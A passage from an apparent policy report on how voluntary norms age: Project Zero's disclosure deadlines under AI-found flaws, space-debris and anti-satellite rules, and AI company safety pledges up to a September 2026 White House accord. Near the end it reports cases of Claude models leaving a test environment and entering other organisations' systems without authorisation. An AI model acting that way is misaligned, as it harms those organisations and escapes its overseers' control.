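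Until 2020, Project Zero published the details of a flaw when the vendor released a patch or on day 90, whichever came first. Willis (2020) explains that some vendors were rushing out shallow patches, which attackers could get around with minor changes. Other vendors objected that the details came out before most users had installed the patch. In a trial called "Full 90", Project Zero therefore waited until day 90 to publish, even if the patch came earlier. If a vendor released a patch on day 20, its users had 70 days to install it before the details came out.

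The trial did not noticeably speed up repairs. Willis (2021) replaced it with "90+30", which gave vendors 90 days to write a patch and users another 30 to install it. He admitted that this gave vendors more time, and expected to shorten both periods gradually, probably to 84 and 28 days in 2022. Instead, "90+30" stayed in place until November 2026.

The change in July 2025 dealt with a different delay. A chip maker, for example, may finish a patch long before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on to their customers. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would publicly name the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but give no technical details. He hoped the phone makers would then ask the chip maker for the patch. Google's AI flaw-finder, Big Sleep, joined the trial.

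### How many repairs came in time

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws, and it counts 95.5% of them as fixed under deadline. For the 1,927 flaws since it introduced a 14-day grace period, the figure is 96.9%, including patches that arrived in the grace period. Vendors fixed 1,629 of those flaws (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. The remaining 60 became public without a patch.

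In February 2015 Google reported that vendors had met the deadline for 85% of all the flaws fixed so far, and for 95% of those both reported and fixed since 1 October. The second figure overstated how often vendors met the deadline because it excluded the slowest cases, such as any flaw reported in October that was still unfixed in February.

Project Zero has no comparison group, so these figures cannot show how much of the speed is due to the deadline. The team also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that have no deadline, in which case part of the gain came from delaying other repairs. Still, vendors were taking six months or more to fix some flaws when the project began, and the deadline probably contributed to the change.

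### Why the policy survived so many revisions

Vendors never agreed to the 90-day deadline, so Google could revise its policy without their consent. It asked for their views, but vendors had no veto, whereas any government has one in the UN's new cyber forum. Results were also easy to count, so Project Zero could tell within a year that "Full 90" had not made vendors fix flaws faster, and it changed the rule again.

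Project Zero enforces its deadline by publishing the flaw, which it can do without a court or a regulator. Vendors had good reason to take the deadline seriously, because the team had extended it in only 10 of 2,103 cases and applied the same rule to Google's own products. Stahie (2021), in *Google's Project Zero Changes the 90-Day Disclosure Policy*, describes the 90-day deadline as widely adopted across the industry, mainly because of Google's example.

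CERT/CC kept its deadline because it could adjust individual cases without changing the rule. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets 45 days, in almost the same words as in 2000, but also lets the centre negotiate another date when necessary. Project Zero applied its deadline strictly, so it had to rewrite the rule whenever the deadline caused problems.

Publishing an unpatched flaw when the deadline passes embarrasses the vendor but also exposes users to attack. Project Zero has responded that it publishes few unpatched flaws and that attackers need considerable skill and effort to turn a typical report into a working attack, but AI has weakened both arguments.

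### Thousands of reports at once

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. According to Anthropic's published running count, its Claude models found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software in the year to 2 November 2026, and the company reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects. That is more than twice as many as Project Zero had reported in eleven years.

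The projects had acknowledged 3,635 of these reports and patched 629 flaws, or about 12%. That rate isn't fairly comparable to Project Zero's 95%, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Still, the figures suggest that people are finding flaws much faster than they can repair them.

Volunteers maintain much of this software. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, argues that they no longer owe these reports special attention. Maintainers used to answer quickly because a researcher was offering them scarce insight and keeping it confidential, Valsorda writes, but now maintainers and attackers can both run a model that finds the same flaws, and the hard part is working out which findings are real. Larger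 organisations may be able to sort the findings themselves. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* promises to agree a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports, and to include a suggested patch where possible. This is considerate, but the deadline runs only from the date of the report, so a flaw has no deadline until Anthropic reports it. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the findings as real, and Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 of those. Some of the rest were duplicates, but the company says that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

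Anthropic also failed to enforce its own 90-day deadline. In mid-2026 the security company VulnCheck noticed that ten findings had passed the deadline without publication and that another 168 would reach it within a month. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) confirmed in November that serious flaws were overdue and gave the maintainers 30 more days. Anthropic had said only that it would "aim" to publish on time, so it is debatable whether this was a breach. It did not explain the delay. It may have held back because publishing hundreds of unpatched flaws in software run by volunteers would do far more harm than publishing a handful each year, as Project Zero did. If so, the threat of publication becomes less credible as the number of flaws grows.

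### Shorter deadlines, or something else

Project Zero and Anthropic decided within three days of each other to shorten their deadlines for disclosing software flaws. From 2 February 2027, Project Zero will publish flaws 60 days after a report, and from 3 January 2028 it will cut this to 30 days. For reports made on or after 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others.

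Both argue that somebody else is now more likely to find the same flaw during the wait. Suppose attackers have a fixed chance of finding it each day. If that chance triples, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 keeps the overall risk of rediscovery about the same. Anthropic reports that the rate is rising but gives no figure, so outsiders cannot check whether 30 days is about right.

Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the disclosure deadline would put users at risk while companies were still learning to work faster. They also warned that they might fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others, and that some vendors would stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Silvanovich says the schedule was gradual because of these objections.

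The two organisations disagree about what to do once a patch is out. Project Zero has dropped the 30 days it allowed for users to install patches, because attackers with AI can almost immediately work out a flaw from its patch. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Project Zero has the better argument if its account of attackers is correct, since the delay would then mostly keep information from defenders. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy wants open-source projects to release patches faster, since AI agents can turn public clues into working attacks.

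Project Zero has also abolished the 14-day grace period, because it had too many reports to negotiate each one with vendors and wanted a rule that computers could apply. It will still make occasional exceptions, as it has for some hardware flaws. Anthropic remains more flexible and may grant 14 extra days to a maintainer who is making progress, and longer for critical infrastructure or for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

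OpenAI has proposed a staged process for handling critical flaws in widely used software, without a fixed deadline. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes five stages. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a patch. They then warn the organisations best placed to protect users, involve governments, and inform more companies. After the patch is public, they help people install it. Maintainers decide whom to tell first, and OpenAI is still asking how long the whole wait should be.

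The process came out of a response to flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, that response took two months, even with help from OpenAI and several security companies. A strict 30-day deadline would have expired halfway through. But the security company Wiz had found the same flaws independently, a risk that shorter deadlines are meant to limit. Project Zero normally refuses to give third parties early warning by sharing its reports, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower patches.

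In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026), Emily Fox of Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, defends the slower approach. She argues that AI's speed cannot override the need for a process that people run and trust. The PHP case supports her view on the few flaws that affect thousands of organisations at once, but a short deadline makes more sense for an ordinary flaw that one vendor can fix alone.

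### The dates on the four measures

| Measure | CERT/CC's 45 days, from 9 October 2000 | Project Zero's 90 days, from 15 July 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| First revision | None known by June 2026, after 308 months | 7 months, when Google added the grace period |
| Time to bite | 0 | 0 |
| First known breach | No clear date, because CERT/CC can negotiate exceptions | 6 months or less, when a Windows flaw became public without a patch |
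| Weakening or withdrawal | None known | 7 months, with the grace period; the 90 days still apply after 148 months |

The cuts to 60 and 30 days require vendors to fix flaws faster, so they count as maintaining the norm rather than weakening it, although vendors also lose some of the time they had come to expect before disclosure. Silvanovich writes that a flaw reported in November 2026 puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported a year earlier. By that account, advances in technology made the 90-day deadline too long after about twelve years, and Google responded within roughly a year, whereas the American guidance on synthetic DNA went unrevised for 13 years. But Project Zero has fixed the dates of its next two cuts, so the deadline will fall to 30 days in January 2028 however quickly AI improves, unless Google revises the policy again.

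## Space: the 25-year debris rule and the pledge against destructive missile tests

In 2002 a joint committee of the world's space agencies set a 25-year deadline for operators to remove dead satellites from low orbit. Operators launched roughly 100 satellites a year at the time, and more than 4,000 in 2025. The committee still allows 25 years, although the American licensing authority and the European Space Agency have both shortened the limit to five.

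A second, much newer space norm dates from April 2022, when the United States promised to stop destroying satellites in missile tests. Such tests had produced some of the worst debris in orbit.

### The debris problem and the 2002 guidelines

The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) estimates that in August 2024 about 54,000 objects larger than 10 cm were in orbit, including about 9,300 working satellites, along with 1.2 million pieces between 1 and 10 cm. Most debris so far has come from causes other than collisions, such as leftover fuel exploding in an old rocket stage. Collisions are the long-term worry because each one makes fragments that can cause others. Donald Kessler described this chain reaction in 1978. ESA expects collisions to add to the debris in low orbit even if nobody launches anything again.

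Low Earth orbit extends up to an altitude of 2,000 km. Near the bottom, drag from the thin air brings a satellite down within a few years, but near the top a satellite can stay up for centuries. An operator can therefore choose an orbit low enough for the satellite to fall by itself, or reserve fuel to steer it down at the end of its mission.

The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) brings together 13 space agencies, including those of the United States, Russia, China, India and Europe. It adopted its debris guidelines by consensus on 15 October 2002. UNOOSA, the United Nations' space office, lists them as non-binding. Under the guidelines, operators should bring a satellite straight down when its mission ends, or leave it in an orbit from which it will fall within 25 years. They should also empty its tanks and drain its batteries so it does not explode.

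In December 2007 the UN General Assembly endorsed similar voluntary guidelines, which its space committee had based on the agencies' text. The UN version advises operators not to leave satellites in low orbit for long, but does not specify a number of years.

### Satellites that fall and satellites that operators steer down

Reported compliance with the 25-year limit is mostly a forecast, because even a satellite that finished its mission on the day the agencies adopted the rule has until October 2027 to come down. ESA calculates how long each dead satellite will stay in its final orbit, and warns that these estimates can change from one annual report to the next.

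The table gives ESA's figures for satellites in low orbit that have reached the end of their lives since 2020, as percentages of each weight class. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Weight | Will fall in time with no action | Operator lowered it, though it would have fallen in time | Operator moved it out of an orbit that was too long-lived | Controlled re-entry | Will overstay 25 years |
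|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 10–100 kg | 86.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 12.3 |
| 100–1,000 kg | 40.0 | 51.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| Over 1,000 kg | 37 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 43 |

Most satellites that complied did so without their operators having to give anything up at the end of the mission. In the 100–1,000 kg class, largely satellites from big commercial fleets, operators steered half of them down even though the rule did not require it. They moved fewer than one in a hundred out of an orbit that would have broken the 25-year limit. Of the heaviest satellites, which do the most damage if they break up, 43% will stay in orbit past the limit.

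A better test of the norm is what operators do with satellites that will exceed the limit without intervention. ESA reports that the share of these satellites that operators brought within the limit ranged from 5% to 85% over the past decade, with a rising trend. A few large fleets account for some of this improvement, and the retirement of a single telecommunications fleet in 2018 and 2019 is visible in the global figures. Rocket operators now deliberately bring down over 65% of their used stages, up from about 10% ten years ago.

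Operators may be choosing low orbits because of the norm. Lemmens, Letizia and colleagues (2026) observe in *Zero Debris Introduction* that satellites in the most popular orbits now fall within 25 years "by selection". But operators of internet satellites also prefer low orbits because signals take less time to travel, so the figures cannot separate compliance with the norm from commercial interest. Whatever the motive, a low orbit is safer than a promise to steer a satellite down, because a satellite that fails without warning will still fall.

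### What large fleets did to the arithmetic

At the end of 2021 the world had just over 4,800 working satellites, according to an announcement carried by SatNews (2022). Launches in 2025 alone added more than four-fifths of that number. Most of the growth has come from constellations, fleets of satellites that work as one system.

The 25-year rule limits how long each satellite may stay, but the danger depends on how many are up there. If operators launch N satellites a year and each one stays in orbit for T years after it dies, the number of dead satellites eventually settles at N × T. With 100 as a round figure for the early 2000s:

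| | Early 2000s | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites launched per year | 100 | 4,000 |
| Dead satellites if each stays 25 years | 2,500 | 100,000 |
| Dead satellites if each stays 5 years | 500 | 20,000 |

These figures are what each limit would permit rather than forecasts, because many satellites come down much sooner. Launches rose 40-fold, so the 25-year rule would permit 40 times as many satellites without anyone breaking it. Cutting the limit to five years offsets only a fivefold rise. To hold the permitted number at 2,500 with 4,000 launches a year, the limit would have to be about seven and a half months. IADC (2025) notes that many constellation operators already limit their satellites' time in orbit after the mission ends to weeks or months.

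A given failure rate also matters more as launches increase. If 4,000 satellites are launched a year and 10% of attempts to dispose of them fail, there will eventually be 400 failures a year, four times the number of satellites launched annually in the early 2000s. ESA writes that the usual target of 90% success will not by itself reduce the amount of debris and that the rate will have to approach 100%.

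### From 25 years to five

Some companies had wanted a shorter limit for years. The journalist Jeff Foust quoted Ron Lopez, who ran the American arm of Astroscale, as saying that the rule made sense when it was new but "probably doesn't make sense any more". Lopez suggested ten years or five. (Astroscale develops spacecraft that remove debris, so it stood to gain from stricter rules.)

The first big change came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites because they use radio. Foreign operators also need its permission to serve American customers. On 29 September 2022, the FCC's commissioners voted 4–0 for a five-year limit with a two-year transition, as Defense Daily reported. The commission said that leaving satellites to come down over decades was "no longer sustainable". The rule took effect on 9 September 2024, according to FCC (2024), and applies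 to satellites that will fall uncontrolled from orbits below 2,000 km.

This norm became binding through licensing, whereas synthetic DNA screening in the United States became a condition of research funding. Licensing covers more companies, because even those that use only private money need a licence.

It helped that most of the industry could meet the new limit with little difficulty. "Most new systems in LEO [low Earth orbit] don't need 25 years," the commissioner Geoffrey Starks said, in remarks quoted by SpaceNews. The limit is hardest on small satellites, many of which have no engine and must stay in whatever orbit a shared rocket puts them in. In ESA's data, about 12% of satellites of 10–100 kg that have stopped working since 2020 will miss the 25-year limit, but about 33% would miss a five-year one.

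ESA adopted a five-year limit for its own projects in 2023 and added a second condition. Between the end of its mission and its re-entry, a satellite must have less than a one in 1,000 chance of hitting anything larger than 1 cm. The second limit is better designed because it adapts without being rewritten. As an orbit fills up, the chance of a collision rises, so a satellite there has to leave sooner. The new standard is hard to meet, though. ESA's *SDM compliance evolution* reports that 57% of the missions to which the agency contributes were highly aligned with its debris principles in reviews up to January 2026. One obstacle is a shortage of launches to orbits low enough to guarantee re-entry within five years.

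In January 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, dropped a proposal to make companies remove the upper stages of their rockets within 25 years. The agency said in *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2026) that it wanted to study the costs and its legal authority further. Rocket companies including SpaceX and Blue Origin had objected on both grounds, according to Gizmodo. The proposal would only have turned the old 25-year limit into law, so its withdrawal left the voluntary norm unchanged.

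In July the FCC replaced its satellite rulebook, mainly to speed up licensing. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) turns some debris requirements from application paperwork into duties for operators. Operators will have to share their satellites' location data, and those with satellites outside geostationary orbit will have to report twice a year on close approaches and re-entries. The order also lets the commission grant some licences conditionally and settle debris questions later. It takes effect 60 days after official publication, except for sections that first need a White House budget office review, according to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026). The commission is still asking whether satellites should have to be able to avoid collisions throughout their descent, as NASA would prefer.

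### Did the standing committee keep the rule current?

The IADC has existed since 1993 and has revised its guidelines four times. The first revision, in September 2007, only clarified the text. The committee then made no further changes for more than twelve years, although ESA dates the big changes in space traffic from 2015. In March 2020 it added a success rate for disposal, and in June 2021 it set further targets. In January 2025 it added a section on constellations, including a recommendation to keep them well apart from each other. The committee now wants at least 90% of disposals to succeed, "with a goal of 99% or better".

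It never touched the 25 years. For large constellations, the 2025 text allows only that the shortest possible stay "may be necessary".

In the committee's defence, the success rate may matter more than the number of years. ESA found that compliance with the five-year limit was only about 10% lower than with the 25-year limit, so most satellites that meet the longer limit also meet the shorter one. But raising the success rate from 90% to 99% would cut failures from 400 a year to 40. The committee has also supplied the shared definitions on which governments and standards bodies built their own rules, and regulators can change a number in an accepted rule more easily than they can create a new rule.

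Even so, the committee fell behind regulators on the 25-year rule. The FCC adopted a stricter limit more than two years before the committee's latest revision, and ESA, a founding member, set itself a stricter limit than the one it had helped to write. The most likely reason is that the committee works by consensus, so any of its 13 agencies can hold up a change, whereas the FCC needed only a majority of its commissioners. The guidelines also have no fixed review date. The committee says only that it may update them as new information becomes available.

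### The pledge not to test

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies up from Earth and hits a satellite without going into orbit itself. The United States, Russia, China and India are the only countries that have destroyed satellites this way. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reports 16 destructive tests since 1968, including tests of other kinds of anti-satellite weapon, which together created more than 6,300 pieces of debris.

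How long debris from a destructive missile test stays in orbit depends heavily on the target's altitude. Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* reports that China's test in January 2007 produced over 3,500 trackable pieces, of which over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. Russia's test in November 2021 produced more than 1,800 at a lower altitude. According to ESA, re-entries of that debris peaked in 2022, though the International Space Station had to avoid some of it that June.

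Prompted by the Russian test, the United States became the first country to pledge not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles, on 18 April 2022. No international law prohibits them, as the Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted at the time. Canada joined in May, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to Arms Control Today's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). By January 2025, 37 countries had followed the United States.

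On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same pledge. SpaceNews (2023) reports 155 votes in favour, nine against and nine abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. Of the four countries that have tested such missiles, only the United States has made the pledge. At least 117 of the governments that voted for the resolution had not made the pledge themselves by January 2025.

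The pledge covers only a country's own tests, unlike the export controls that are meant to stop missiles from spreading. A country that has made the pledge can still develop the missiles, test them without hitting anything, and use them in a war. It can also test a weapon that goes into orbit before approaching its target, and it can jam or hack satellites.

The United States probably gave up little by making the pledge, too. The Secure World Foundation argues that these missiles have limited military value, because everybody can see who fired one and the debris threatens the attacker's own satellites. Destroying a single satellite also achieves less against a network of thousands. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar argument in *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. The United States had not destroyed a satellite since 2008,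 and none of the 37 countries that later joined the pledge had ever done so.

No country is publicly known to have conducted a destructive test since the pledge in April 2022, but that is weak evidence that the pledge works. Sixteen tests in about 54 years is roughly one every three and a half years. If tests happened at random at that rate, there would be about a one in four chance of a gap this long without any pledge.

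The pledge's great advantage over the UN's cyber norms is that violations are easier to detect. A government can deny that it hacked a power station, but it can't hide a cloud of fragments that many countries are tracking. The pledge's narrow wording helps, since outsiders can see whether a missile has destroyed a satellite but would struggle to agree on what counts as a space weapon. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes how the United States and its allies moved from arguing over how to classify objects in space to judging conduct. Russia and China had proposed a treaty, which the United States opposed.

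### The dates on the four measures

| Measure | 25-year rule, from 15 October 2002 | Missile test pledge, from 18 April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First revision | Just under 59 months for the guidelines; none for the 25 years after 289 months | None known after 55 months |
| Time to bite | 0 | 0 |
| First known breach | No clear date, since no satellite retired under the rule can overstay before October 2027 | None known |
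| Weakening or withdrawal | None after 289 months | None known after 55 months |

The 25-year rule looks almost unchanged on these measures because its text stayed the same even as launch traffic outgrew it. The limit had become too long by September 2022 at the latest, when the FCC voted for a shorter one, just under 20 years after the agencies adopted the 25-year rule.

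## Joint AI pledges from 2017 to 2026

Most joint safety pledges by AI researchers and companies contain no number like the 25 years in the debris rule, so they had few specifics that technical progress could make outdated, but some still lost force. The early pledges came from researchers and from individual companies that influenced the rest of the industry. Since 2023, companies have mostly made their pledges to governments, which formally announced them but had no means of enforcing them.

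### The early promises

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where the molecular biologists had met in 1975. The participants produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Under these principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and AI systems that improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict controls. Thousands of people later signed the principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

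A funding agency turned the biologists' conclusions into detailed rules within 16 months. The AI principles do not specify who should do what, and no funder adopted them. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018 but made nothing compulsory.

It is hard to say when anyone broke the Asilomar principles. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute quoted them in an open letter, said developers were not planning with the care the principles required, and asked laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading laboratory did. Elon Musk, who signed both the principles and the letter, founded a competing AI company, xAI, that year.

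OpenAI took a more specific step in 2019, when it limited the release of GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. On 14 February it released only a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion, and promised to discuss the decision publicly in six months. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November.

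OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the model also had little point by then, because two recent Brown University graduates had released their own version of the same size in August, at an estimated computing cost of about $50,000. OpenAI had always presented the delay as temporary, so its end was not really decay. But the episode suggests that one company acting alone could hold back a capability for roughly six months. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own servers, partly for safety. This also let the company charge for access, which gave it a reason to keep withholding the weights.

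### Google's weapons pledge and the turn to military work

By contrast, keeping Google's promise meant turning away a large customer. The company had been helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven, and thousands of employees protested. On 7 June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. Pichai added that Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cyber security and training.

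Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In the announcement, Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that companies and governments in democracies should work together to support national security. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees had complained in 2024 that the company's military contracts conflicted with the principles, though Google denied breaking them.

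By then its rivals had begun doing defence work. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses, though it still forbade customers to develop weapons. That December it announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril on defence against drones. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic began supplying its Claude models to them through the contractor Palantir. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

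### What seven companies promised the White House

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to have internal and external testers check their models for dangerous abilities, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

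The July text applied to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2. It therefore exempted every model then on the market, but would cover the next advance by any developer. That advance came in less than eight months, if one counts Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which was released in March 2024 and beat GPT-4 on most of the usual tests.

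For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company". This made sense for companies that trailed the leaders and might not have passed GPT-4 for years, but "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to the date of signing, the duties cover more and more models as a company improves. If it refers to the date of each release, a company could launch a slightly weaker version of its best model without taking on any duties, even if that version was far more capable than anything on sale in 2023.

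The duration is just as open to argument. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) says the companies intended the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Congress has passed no such law. California, New York and the European Union have legislated on some of the same issues, and the sentence does not specify whose regulations count, so a company that wanted to leave could claim that its promise had already expired, though none is known to have tried. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out that revoking President Biden's AI order did not undo the companies' own commitments.

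### How well the companies kept those promises

The same 2025 study is the most thorough check so far. The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had itself published by 31 December 2024, and gave a point for each indicator that this material showed the company had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 cases. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

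The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers doubt that the earlier start explains much of the gap. They suggest that the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

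Their own figures support this. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies building the most capable models, and those six took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Inflection got no visible benefit from signing early, so the gap between the July and September signatories probably reflects what kind of company signed first.

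Protection of model weights was the weakest item, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, got two points out of three. The study also gives the overall figure as 22.9% in one place, but the individual scores it describes work out to 17%. Rewards for reporting flaws were the second-weakest item, at 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, then the federal body for testing models.

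Labelling AI-generated content scored highest, at 92.2%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The eight that made them averaged 83.9%, still better than on any other commitment. An industry standard for such labels already existed, and six of the eight sat on its steering committee.

These scores measure disclosure, but only one of the eight commitments included a promise to disclose anything. A zero means the researchers found no public proof. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero for weight security may have had good security but not described it publicly, since details could help thieves, and a few of them barely develop models at all. The scoring was generous in places. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children for working with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms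 prevents the detection of abuse.

Public evidence also cannot settle whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but companies also do this to sell their models. The researchers scored companies at a single date, so readers cannot tell from the results whether a low-scoring company had dropped a practice or never started it. The study is good evidence that compliance was uneven by the end of 2024, but it does not establish when any decay occurred.

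### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

The next joint pledge did include a date. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list was much more international than the White House's and included Zhipu AI of China, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*.

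AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records three intended outcomes, on risk management, accountability and transparency. Each company would assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and explain how it planned to stay below them. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* also includes commitments to monitor whether safeguards are still adequate, take account of emerging best practice, and assign people and money to the work. Companies should be open about all this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information.

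The duty not to deploy is the strictest promise AI companies have jointly made. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, began with it when she presented the commitments. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has reached them, so how strict the duty is depends on policies that the companies had mostly not yet written at the time.

The signatories had until the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, to publish those policies. Their number had grown to 20 when *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, listed 12 companies with a published policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. That count slightly overstates how many met the deadline, because xAI had only a draft by the time of the summit and did not finish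 it until August. Mistral and Zhipu AI were among the signatories missing from METR's list.

A substantial share of the signatories missed the only deadline in the text and faced no consequences. The Paris summit focused mostly on investment and opportunity, and the governments there did not check which signatories had complied. The commitment was fairly easy to meet, since the companies only had to publish a document. Most of those that missed the deadline trailed the leading developers, which makes the lapse less dangerous but also means they cannot blame it on technology moving too fast for them.

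More seriously, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report. The accusation is plausible but unproven, because Google had called the first release experimental and the commitments do not define when a release counts.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed a new pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House. The administration also calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Pichai signed for Google, Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed a pledge in 2023, did not sign this one.

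The 2026 safety accord followed a series of embarrassing incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, along with similar disclosures by OpenAI and Meta. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a poll from that month in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing development would be good.

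The commitment takes up about a page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company promises four "layers":

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
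- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies will also meet regularly to update standards as models improve, and they accept that turning the measures into law may one day make sense. The accord cannot be enforced, but Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

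The companies promised more checking and less openness than in 2023. The outside auditor and board committee address a complaint from the researchers who scored the earlier commitments, who said nobody had created a way to monitor them. But none of the four layers requires the companies to tell the public anything. Unless they choose to publish their auditors' findings, outsiders won't be able to repeat the 2025 study on this accord.

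Another voluntary arrangement from 2026 has the same problem. Under an executive order of 2 June, the US government reviews frontier models before wide release, using a framework it has kept confidential. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from the progressive Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that parts might have to remain secret, but wanted to know the standards and how the process works.

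Supporters of the accord disagreed about how much it had settled. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a route to a self-regulatory standard but thought it left other questions unanswered.

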